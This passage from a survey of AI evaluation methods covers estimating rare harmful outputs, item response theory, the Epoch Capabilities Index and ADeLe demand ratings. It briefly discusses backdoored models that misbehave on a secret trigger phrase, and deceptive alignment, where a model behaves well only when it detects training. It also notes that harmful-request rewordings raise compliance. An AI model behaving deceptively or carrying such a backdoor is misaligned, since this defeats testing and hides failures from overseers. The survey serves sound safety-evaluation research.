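Even a very low bound may not be low enough for a popular model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. To show by the rule of three that failures average less than one a day, an evaluator would need about 7.5 billion trials without a failure, equal to three days of ChatGPT's entire traffic. Direct sampling with $n$ trials also can't distinguish between rates far below $1/n$. *Estimating the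 Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that direct sampling will almost always give an estimate of zero whether the true rate is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. Estimating such low rates therefore requires more information from each trial than whether it passed.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query that usually gets a refusal may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's *elicitation probability* and uses it to forecast failures that did not occur during testing.

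Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in roughly a straight line once the score is high enough. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in their sample and extend it. If the line holds, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides $-\ln p$ for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has $-\ln p = 16$, a probability of about one in nine million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has $-\ln p = 8$, or about one in 3,000. A test of those 1,000 queries would probably produce no failures. The forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 queries is then $-\ln p = 4$, or 1.8%, and for the riskiest of 100,000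 it is 13.5%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Most experiments replaced the chance of any harmful answer with the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from the model's word probabilities.

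The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, so some of the rest must have missed by much more. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method, and underestimates give false reassurance. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled real answers and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

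The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and attackers who adapt to the model will violate this assumption. It also assumes that the ten riskiest test queries fall in the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. If some rare type of query fails for an unrelated reason and the sample contains none of them, the line can't predict it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so extending them to billions of queries assumes that the line stays straight beyond the tested range.

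Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measure elicitation probabilities with fewer samples by using importance weighting, here applied to answers instead of questions. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations (activation steering). They then sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.

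Angell and colleagues also randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests into two groups. Estimates from 30% of them were good predictors of the worst-case risk among the rest. But most requests probably had rewordings in both groups, so this was an easier test than forecasting risk for new requests.

Liu and colleagues' method does not need an unsafe version of the model. It generates many answers in parallel with the original model, pausing at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event and drop some of the others. It adjusts the weights of the copies so that the final estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, though the estimate can still be very noisy. On one story prompt, where the true chance of a toxic continuation was about 1 in 80,000, the method was 0.18 to 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling. The best result came from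 grouping partial answers by the model's activations early on and by a toxicity score later. Using the toxicity score throughout was worse than direct sampling. Evaluators can also reuse the samples if they broaden their definition of harm. With a much broader definition on another prompt, this method had errors of 1% to 14%, compared with about 60% for two methods that sample from an altered model.

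### Modelling activations

All of these methods depend on finding or generating examples of the failure, or at least queries that come close to it. Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability of an output that never appears in the sample, by modelling the activations that lead to it.

Wu and Hilton's *quadratic logit decomposition* estimates the probability of an output that may never appear in testing. For $n$ random inputs, it records the activations just before the model chooses its output. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, one that points towards the target output and a remainder. Combining every first part with every remainder gives $n^2$ artificial sets of activations, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 real inputs, and the method calculates how many of them would produce the target. A forecaster could similarly estimate the chance of a day that is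 both extremely hot and extremely windy without having seen one. If each condition occurs on one day in 1,000 and the two are independent, both will occur on about one day in a million.

The researchers compared the activation method with two forms of importance sampling, which search for inputs that produce the target output and weight them to correct for the search. The tests used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled Python code. Each target was a single token (a word or part of a word) with a true probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, while the researchers used 4.3 billion runs on each kind of input to find the true probabilities. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the activation method and then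 direct sampling.

Wu and Hilton still think activation methods are worth developing, because importance sampling doesn't work when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input for a chosen output is practically impossible. But one can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the outputs as random.

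The main weakness of the activation method is its assumption of independence. In the weather example, the estimate would be far too low if the same storms brought both heat and wind. Even uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other at their extremes. Parulekar and Liu (2026) re-tested the same models and targets in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that the activation method tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest outputs. For those outputs, importance sampling often estimated exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's comparison had adjusted each method's estimates using known true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice.

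Parulekar and Liu's method splits a rare event into a series of likelier steps, much as a one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive one-in-ten events. It searches among activations rather than texts, using a distribution fitted to real activations. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's activation method on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method did better because it tends to overestimate. The smallest true probabilities are also uncertain, since an output with a probability of $10^{-9}$ would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

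Both activation methods can count activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits on harmful behaviour. These experiments do not show that the methods work on large models or on failures that develop over a whole conversation.

### Trained models and the worst case

Wu and colleagues expect results like their circuit theorem to hold for neural networks, but they have not proved it. Such a theorem would show that some networks of a given size have failures that testing would miss, but not that training tends to produce such networks. The proof builds its faulty circuit by placing a block of failures at an arbitrary position, and ordinary training has no obvious reason to create such a block. An evaluator who thinks such faults are very unlikely can reasonably take a long run of successes as strong evidence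 that a model is sound, but that conclusion depends partly on a belief about training that the tests have not checked.

An attacker can train a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase, which random tests would be very unlikely to include. Wu and Hilton discuss a related possibility called deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only when it detects signs that it is being trained. Its failures would be concentrated in the situations that tests leave out.

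Models without a hidden trigger can also behave very differently on similar inputs. When Angell and colleagues had a harmful request reworded in 25 ways without trying to trick the model, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply rose from $5\times10^{-12}$ for the original to 0.15% for the riskiest version. The first figure is too small to confirm by direct sampling, but changes of several orders of magnitude were common across requests and models. A model's refusal of one wording is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse another.

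The circuit theorem leaves open what an evaluator could learn from a model's weights. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Wilson Wu and colleagues that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any samples, and can be more accurate than sampling even for rare events. So far it applies to wide networks with random weights and inputs that follow a bell curve, a setting simple enough to analyse mathematically. The method's guarantees do not cover trained language models, whose weights have a much more complicated structure.

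## Statistical models that infer underlying abilities from test results

Wu and colleagues proved that an evaluator who assumes nothing about a model has to test it separately in every unrelated environment. Evaluators can use fewer tests if they assume that a few underlying abilities determine a model's results on many tasks, so that its answers to some questions help predict its answers to others. *Item response theory* (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, expresses this assumption as a formula. It estimates test-takers' abilities and the difficulty of each question together, from a table of right and wrong answers.

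### Ability, difficulty and information

The *two-parameter logistic model* gives the probability that model $m$ answers item $x$ correctly as

$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha_x(\theta_m-\delta_x)\big),\qquad\text{where}\quad\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $\delta_x$ is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The *discrimination*, $\alpha_x$, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. If the discrimination is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model three units below it succeeds 5% of the time.

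Suppose three items have discriminations of 1 and known difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, and a model fails only the hardest. If its ability were 0, the chance of this pattern would be 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.88, or about 32%. The chance would be 47% at an ability of 1 and 42% at an ability of 2. The most likely ability is about 1.2.

Nobody knows the item difficulties beforehand, so the evaluator runs many models on many items and searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the results most likely. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The unit is also arbitrary. Once the evaluator has fixed the item parameters, two models can answer different questions and still receive comparable ability estimates.

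An answer is most informative when the evaluator could not have guessed it. For the two-parameter model, the *information* that an item carries about ability is

$$I=\alpha_x^2\,p(1-p).$$

If a model has an ability of 1 and all items have a discrimination of 1, the model answers an item of difficulty 1 correctly with probability $p=0.5$, and the item carries information of 0.25. An item of difficulty 4 has $p\approx0.047$ and carries information of about 0.045, because the model will almost certainly fail it. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. Sixteen items of difficulty 1 give a standard error of 0.5, while the same precision would take about 89 items of difficulty 4.

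An *adaptive test* chooses items near the model's level. It starts from a rough estimate of the model's ability, gives the model the most informative item, updates the estimate and repeats. Selecting items by information can also shorten a fixed test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that Kipnis and colleagues reduced six benchmarks to less than 3% of their 28,632 items, and that Hofmann and colleagues built an adaptive test for language models called Fluid Benchmarking.

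These savings depend on the formula being roughly right. Information from separate items adds up only if, among models of equal ability, success on one item does not predict success on another. Five questions about a passage that some models misread break this condition, as do leaked questions that some models have memorised.

### Several abilities

A single number cannot describe a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in history. *Multidimensional* IRT gives each model a list of abilities, $\Theta_m$, and each item a list of *loadings*, $K_x$, which set how much each ability counts for that item:

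$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha_x(\langle\Theta_m,K_x\rangle-\delta_x)\big).$$

The angle brackets mean that each ability is multiplied by its loading and the products are added. Suppose the two abilities are reasoning and recall, and an item has a loading of 0.5 on each. A model with reasoning 2 and recall 0 has the same total as a model with 1 on both, so they have the same chance of success. Their chances would differ on an item that depends only on reasoning. The formula lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which is unrealistic for items that need both, such as a physics problem that requires remembering an equation and using it.

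Test results do not determine a unique set of underlying abilities. An analyst could replace two inferred abilities, such as reasoning and recall, with their sum and difference, adjust the loadings to match, and get exactly the same predictions. Extra constraints can favour one set of abilities over another, but the names researchers give them are still interpretations.

### Predicting results on tasks a model has not taken

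*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) measures how well these methods predict a model's accuracy across many tasks. It introduces the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset (WILD), which contains the answers of 65 models from 26 organisations to 109,564 items. The items come from 27 benchmarks, divided into 163 tasks such as MMLU's questions on world religions.

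The researchers split the models at random 20 times, each time into 55 training models and 10 test models. They fitted the item parameters to the training models' answers on every task. They also divided the tasks at random into two groups. Each test model answered a few items from one group, and the researchers estimated its abilities from those answers. They then predicted its accuracy on other items from the same tasks (*interpolation*) and on tasks from the other group (*extrapolation*).

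The main formula includes three abilities, one of which is general and affects every item. When a new model takes the test, the program chooses each item to reduce the uncertainty in its predictions of the model's performance on the target tasks as much as possible. It need not measure every ability precisely, because some may hardly matter for those tasks.

With items drawn from 16 tasks, 16 answers were enough to predict accuracy on 112 other tasks with a *mean absolute error* (the average gap between predicted and measured accuracy) below 7 percentage points. With 128 answers, the error fell below 6 points. Some of this error is unavoidable because Krumdick and colleagues compared each prediction with a model's score on only 128 items. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 128 items will differ from 70% by about 3 points on average.

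The number of items is a poor measure of cost because some items cost far more to run than others. For GPT-4o, an average item from a set of puzzles about damaged tables costs 60 times as much as a question on world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore chose items by how much they were expected to help the forecast per token, based on the average number of tokens the training models had used on each item. This cut the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Simply choosing the cheapest items worked much worse.

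The study compared its method, a three-ability IRT model, with three other prediction methods. The simplest uses average scores on each task, and can't use a test model's answers to improve predictions for tasks that model hasn't taken. Single-ability IRT did about as well as the three-ability version when both chose a fixed set of up to 32 items, but fell behind with more. Linear regression fits a separate equation for each target task, which gives it an advantage over the IRT methods. It did best when all the test items came from one task, and it overtook the three-ability method when both had 1,024 chosen items.

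Extra abilities help less when the goal is to predict other items from the same task. For a single task, the mean absolute errors in percentage points were:

| Method | 2 items | 16 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, adjusted towards the training models' average | 15.17 | 8.52 | 4.11 |
| Linear regression | 10.20 | 6.33 | 3.74 |
| IRT, one ability, equal discriminations | 11.76 | 6.91 | 3.52 |
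| IRT, one ability, varying discriminations | 8.93 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| IRT, three abilities | 8.53 | 5.46 | 3.38 |

The 112 extrapolation tasks were new to the test models, but the 55 training models had already taken them, and their answers determined the difficulty, discrimination and loadings of every item. The study therefore shows that an evaluator can skip tests that many other models have taken, but not that 16 answers can predict performance on a newly written task. The items in such a task would have no parameters until a range of models had tried them.

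Predicting results on a new item requires estimating its parameters from its content. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) develops a multidimensional model that does this and applies it to questions from both familiar and unfamiliar scenarios. *Beyond Scores* (2026) links each mathematics item to the abilities it requires, then uses these links to predict which items 41 models answer correctly. It scores the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer was given a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was above 0.81 for new items from the same benchmark and between 0.77 and 0.81 for items from another. All the benchmarks tested mathematics, so these results show transfer only between similar tests.

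WILD's main analysis also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they cost more to run and have extra settings, such as how long to reason. In a small check, Krumdick and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 tasks, taking test items from eight and extrapolating to the other eight, and found no significant loss of accuracy when it reasoned. One model is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, which now include most leading models. The strongest models in WILD, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old.

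### The Epoch Capabilities Index

WILD required every model's answer to every item. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies nearly the same formula to whole benchmark scores, which are much easier to collect. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, modelled the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. The formula can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. If many models have taken both an old benchmark and a newer one, their scores show how much harder the newer one is.

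Epoch AI's *Overview* reports that the index used 41 benchmarks. The index's scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify for the index. The current version reports a range of plausible values for every model except the two anchors, whose values are fixed.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the slope by comparing two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

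The slope, together with the amount of noise in a benchmark's scores, determines how precisely one score can locate a model on the index. Epoch AI assumes that scores vary around the curve with a standard deviation of $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, where $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise at 50%. Dividing this by the steepness of the curve, $\alpha_b\,\mu(1-\mu)$, converts it into uncertainty about the index:

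$$\frac{2\sigma_b}{\alpha_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}.$$

If $\sigma_b$ is 5 percentage points for both benchmarks, estimating the index of a model at 145.4 from its ARC-AGI score gives an uncertainty of about 1 index point, compared with 2.5 from its WeirdML score. For a model 20 points higher, whose expected ARC-AGI score is 98.5%, the uncertainties are 3.9 from ARC-AGI and 3.3 from WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore more sensitive near its own difficulty, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range. Benchmark makers face the same choice between writing questions of similar difficulty, which separate similar models well, and questions of widely varying difficulty, which take longer to saturate.

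One number per model reproduces many benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues report that their formula explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The researchers fitted the formula to these same scores, so the figures do not show how well it predicts new ones. Its errors also varied by model family. Claude models tended to do better than expected on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse.

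The estimates are less reliable at the frontier. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores fall on the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index despite being very capable in its own field, and that a model trained for particular benchmarks can get an index that is too high. New data can also change the index of an old model, because Epoch AI refits all the values together.

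### Mixed abilities inside a benchmark

The index treats each benchmark as a single test, but a benchmark's items may depend on different abilities. In September 2026, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) looked for such mixtures with *BenchMIRT*, which fitted a multidimensional model to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six benchmarks test general reasoning, and the other ten belong to a suite of safety tests. Although the method had no information about which were which, its two main dimensions matched this division, and did so each time the researchers repeated the analysis.

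Benchmark results did not always track the ability that evaluators expected. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes and is usually counted as a safety benchmark, but its results tracked general reasoning much more closely than safety. One BBQ item describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and to answer it a model has to keep track of who did what. A low score may therefore reflect poor reading as well as bias.

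WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. In Ai2's version, a model scores well if it refuses to give this knowledge or lacks it. Models with stronger general reasoning tended to score lower, so a weak model could look safe on this benchmark only because it lacks the knowledge.

Two other benchmarks each contained distinct groups of questions. WildJailbreak mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that check whether a model refuses too often. Results on the harmful requests tracked safety, while results on the harmless ones tracked general reasoning. In HarmBench, results on ordinary harmful requests tracked safety, but results on requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, tracked it much less closely. Two models with the same HarmBench score could therefore pose quite different risks.

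*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a separate audit of HarmBench, also found that one dimension was not enough to explain the results, but its exploratory analysis could not establish what the additional dimensions measured. Ai2's labels are plausible because they match the content of the questions, but a dimension called "safety" could also reflect something else that safety-trained models share, such as a tendency to refuse.

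### What the general factor means

These methods work partly because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, even very different ones. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The equivalent figure for WILD was almost 70%.

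Psychologists found a similar pattern in human test scores more than a century ago and have argued about its cause ever since. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) separates two claims that the phrase "general intelligence" can blur. The first is the statistical claim that a single number summarises the scores well, and the second is that a single capacity in the mind causes them. The first can be true without the second, for example if every test draws on many small skills and the tests share some of them.

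There are further reasons to expect a general factor in language models' test results. Newer models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations. Epoch AI gives this as a partial explanation for some of the highest correlations in its data. Developers also train their models on overlapping collections of text and work towards the same well-known benchmarks.

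Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" world, where the abilities are separate and developers invest in improving all of them. The two worlds would produce similar benchmark tables, but the deep world is the only one where a high general score is a reason to expect success on a task that no developer has worked on.

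The evidence in that analysis slightly favours the contingent world. The largest component of the scores explained about half the variance. A second, borderline significant component separated models that were good at agentic tasks from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The models at the agentic end were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on agentic coding. If one ability determined all the scores, this work should have improved their mathematics just as much. The author considers this weak evidence and suggests testing more directly whether general scores predict results on an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data. This is hard to do because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

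Another proposal is that the general factor mostly reflects model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the question sets. The number of parameters in a model explained 47% of the variation in this factor.

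Kearns's *structured capabilities model* changes the standard analysis in two ways. It lets the logarithm of the parameter count influence each ability, an idea borrowed from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size. It also converts each score $s$ to

$$\log\frac{s-c}{1-s},$$

where $c$ is the score expected from guessing, because equal gains in ability do not produce equal gains in accuracy near the floor or the ceiling. In this model, the dominant factor gave way to three factors that accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion caused by size.

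The thesis's results suggest a different cause. When Kearns converted the scores but gave the model no information about size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the conversion was enough to split the dominant factor. Including size improved two standard measures that balance fit against complexity, but slightly worsened the measures of fit alone.

Model size also leaves much of the general pattern unexplained. The average rank correlation between question sets was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores that size alone would predict. Some of the remaining correlation could come from aspects of scale that the analysis did not include, such as the amount of training text.

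Kearns also tested the model's predictions by leaving out one question set at a time. Each method estimated abilities from the other 18 sets, used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing set to fit how those abilities related to it, and predicted the highest 20%. The main competitor was an *observational scaling law*, which compresses benchmark scores into a few components but does not account separately for errors specific to one test. The average squared error on the converted scale was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for the observational scaling law and 3.56 for size alone.

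The structured model beat the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.637$). About 70% of the gap between their averages came from a single set, on temporal sequences. The thesis therefore doesn't establish that the structured model predicts better. It provides stronger evidence that abilities inferred from test results contain information that size doesn't, because size alone did worst on all 19 sets.

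On this evidence, the general factor reflects more than parameter count, but it is not clearly a single ability. It can still help predict a typical model's results, but it is less reliable for a model with an unusual training history. In WILD, the hardest model to predict was Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, which its developer had specialised for mathematics.

### Dependence on the models and items

The number and size of the factors change with the sample. *ADELE technical blog* (2026) contrasts a study by Ilić that found one factor with a study by Burnell and colleagues that found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Krakauer divided models by release date and analysed their scores on four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for those released from September 2024, when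 reasoning models began to appear. The change may be real, but the earlier group contained only eight models and the later group only four. With four models, the first component explains at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are.

A larger sample of models does not necessarily add much information. Kearns's 4,395 models came from a public leaderboard, and Krumdick and colleagues point out that most models on it are adaptations of a few base models. Models adapted from the same base are likely to have similar results for reasons that have little to do with how abilities are organised in general.

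Evaluators most often need to predict results for a new model that is stronger than its predecessors, which is the case where the fitted methods perform worst. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) ranked models by their true average scores, fitted several methods to models from the bottom 50% or 70%, and tested them on the top 30%. A plain average over a random sample of questions was more accurate than every method that relied on patterns in the weaker models' answers, including one based on IRT. The one exception, AIPW, performed about as well as the random sample.

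WILD's splits are easier in this respect because Krumdick and colleagues chose the test models at random, so most were no stronger than the best training models. Their treatment of extreme items also assumes that new models resemble old ones. If every training model failed an item, the results put no upper limit on its difficulty, so the method predicts that the next model will fail it too. This works well for models of the same generation, but a breakthrough model might solve many of these items, and the method would predict none of those successes.

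Testing too few AI models also makes complicated formulas risky. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) fitted IRT formulas of varying complexity to the results of nine reference models, then used them to predict results left out of the fit. In three of four test categories, the more complicated formulas matched the known results better but predicted the left-out results worse. WILD has more models, but its three-ability formula still estimates about four numbers for each item from 55 right-or-wrong answers.

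Average errors can hide these problems. Suppose a method predicts a 70% chance of success for every item in a task, and the model gets 70% of them right. The method's error for the task is zero, even though it doesn't predict which items the model will fail. *Learning More from Less* (2026) found that one IRT-based method had deceptively low average errors because its predictions stayed close to the overall average or its mistakes cancelled out. With ten test items from the image benchmark SEED-Bench-2-Plus, the method predicted only 59% of individual results correctly. WILD's headline figure is also an error in task averages, so it is better evidence of how well WILD predicts a model's overall score on a task than of how well it predicts which items the model will get wrong.

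The range of items also limits the conclusions. Most of WILD's tasks are short and have a clear right answer, and Krumdick and colleagues acknowledge that long assignments, extended conversations and complex tool use may need abilities that these items do not measure. An item's fitted difficulty can't fill this gap, because it is inferred from earlier models' answers and doesn't explain why the item is hard.

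## Scales of task difficulty: cognitive demands and human completion time

With item response theory, an evaluator usually can't place a new task on the scale until several models have tried it. Two other methods define difficulty without using any model's results. ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) rates how much a task demands each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An evaluator can place a new task on either scale before any model tries it, then use a model's past results to predict whether that model will succeed.

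### Rating what an item demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, Nature, 2026) provides a scoring rubric for each of the 18 dimensions. Eleven are cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five are kinds of knowledge, such as natural science or everyday facts. The last two are sources of difficulty that have little to do with ability. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, and *volume* rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need. A nineteenth measure, *unguessability*, is calculated directly from the number of answer options.

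Each rubric describes six levels, from 0 to 5. Level $l$ is meant to indicate that a group of $10^l$ people would have a better than 95% chance of including someone who gets the item right, so level 3 corresponds to a group of 1,000. For most kinds of knowledge, the levels follow schooling, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5.

GPT-4o rated each item on each dimension. The researchers gave it the dimension's rubric and the item, and told it to reason step by step and finish with a whole number. It produced about 290,000 ratings for 16,108 items. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the items come from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks and include law school admission questions, chemistry problems and olympiad mathematics.

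To check GPT-4o's ratings, people rated a sample of 900 items separately and then settled on a consensus. On an index where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means ratings that vary as much as random ones, the people agreed with each other at 0.83 before the consensus, and GPT-4o agreed with the consensus at 0.86. By this measure, GPT-4o was about as reliable as a human rater.

### Ability profiles

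Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on all the items: six from OpenAI, five of Meta's Llama models and four small reasoning models from DeepSeek. To measure a model's logical reasoning, they took the items with a logical demand of 3 and no other demand above 3, and calculated the share the model got right. They did the same at the other levels and fitted a falling logistic curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. A model with an ability of 4 therefore fails about half of the level-4 items, although the score is easy to misread as mastery of that level.

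Repeating this for every dimension gives the model's *ability profile*. A profile depends only on that model's results, so unlike the abilities in item response theory, it doesn't change when other models are added to the comparison. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for general readers, reports that results on knowledge-heavy items depended strongly on model size and training, while reasoning models gained most on logic, abstraction and social inference. Within the Llama and DeepSeek families, gains on nearly every dimension were clearly smaller between the two largest models than between smaller ones.

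The same ratings also describe benchmarks, which helps explain why a model's scores can seem to show both that it can reason and that it can't. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored near the maximum on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of the olympiad benchmark OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard half. GSM8K's items have low reasoning demands, while those in the easy half of OlymMATH are mostly around level 3 and many more in the hard half are at level 4. The model's ability lies close to levels 3 and 4, where its success rate falls fastest as demands increase. By contrast, GPQA's hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, is harder than the full set because it requires more knowledge, although its reasoning demands are slightly lower.

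Zhou and colleagues apply this analysis to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues concluded from puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi that reasoning models break down on harder problems. Adding discs mostly raises the volume rating, while the reasoning ratings stay in the middle of the scale. Zhou and colleagues therefore see the breakdown as an ordinary decline in performance as tasks get longer. This reading is reasonable but depends on their rubrics, which count a long chain of similar steps as volume. Someone who thinks that keeping track of a long plan is part of reasoning could accept every rating and still agree with Shojaee and colleagues.

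### From ratings to a chance of success

One item in the battery is a question about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o rated the question's demand for applied science, which includes medicine, at 5. It rated natural science at 4, and comprehension, logical reasoning and atypicality at 3 each. The other 13 ratings were between 0 and 2.

Suppose a model has an ability of 4 on every dimension. The simplest of the paper's prediction methods passes each gap between ability $a_i$ and demand $d_i$ through the logistic function from the previous section. For applied science this gives $\sigma(4-5)=0.27$, for natural science $\sigma(0)=0.50$ and for a demand of 0 it gives 0.98. If the question has ten answer options, the chance of a lucky guess, $g$, is 0.1. The method then combines the 19 numbers into one:

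$$S=\left[\frac{1}{19}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma(a_i-d_i)^{\,r}+g^{\,r}\right)\right]^{1/r}.$$

The setting $r$ controls how much the lowest numbers pull down the result. At $r = 0.25$, which ranked items best in the paper's tests, the predicted chance of success is 75%.

That is probably too high. If the model's ability in applied science were 2 instead of 4, the prediction would fall only to 70%, because the many easy demands dilute the hard one. But a model that lacks the necessary medical knowledge will usually fail. Across the 15 models, this formula's predictions differed from observed success rates by about 11 percentage points on average.

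The main method is an *assessor*, a separate predictor that learns from the model's past results which demands affect its success. Zhou and colleagues trained one for each model using a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts items by their ratings into small groups of similar items, for example by whether applied science is above 4 and then by whether comprehension is above 2. For a new item, the tree predicts a success rate equal to the share of items in the matching group that the model got right. The forest then averages the trees' predictions. If three trees put the question about the 58-year-old man in groups where the model succeeded 35%, 40% and 45% of the time, their average prediction is 40%.

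### How well the predictions hold up

Zhou and colleagues tested the assessors on new items from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it. They measured ranking by AUROC, the chance that a success receives a higher prediction than a failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

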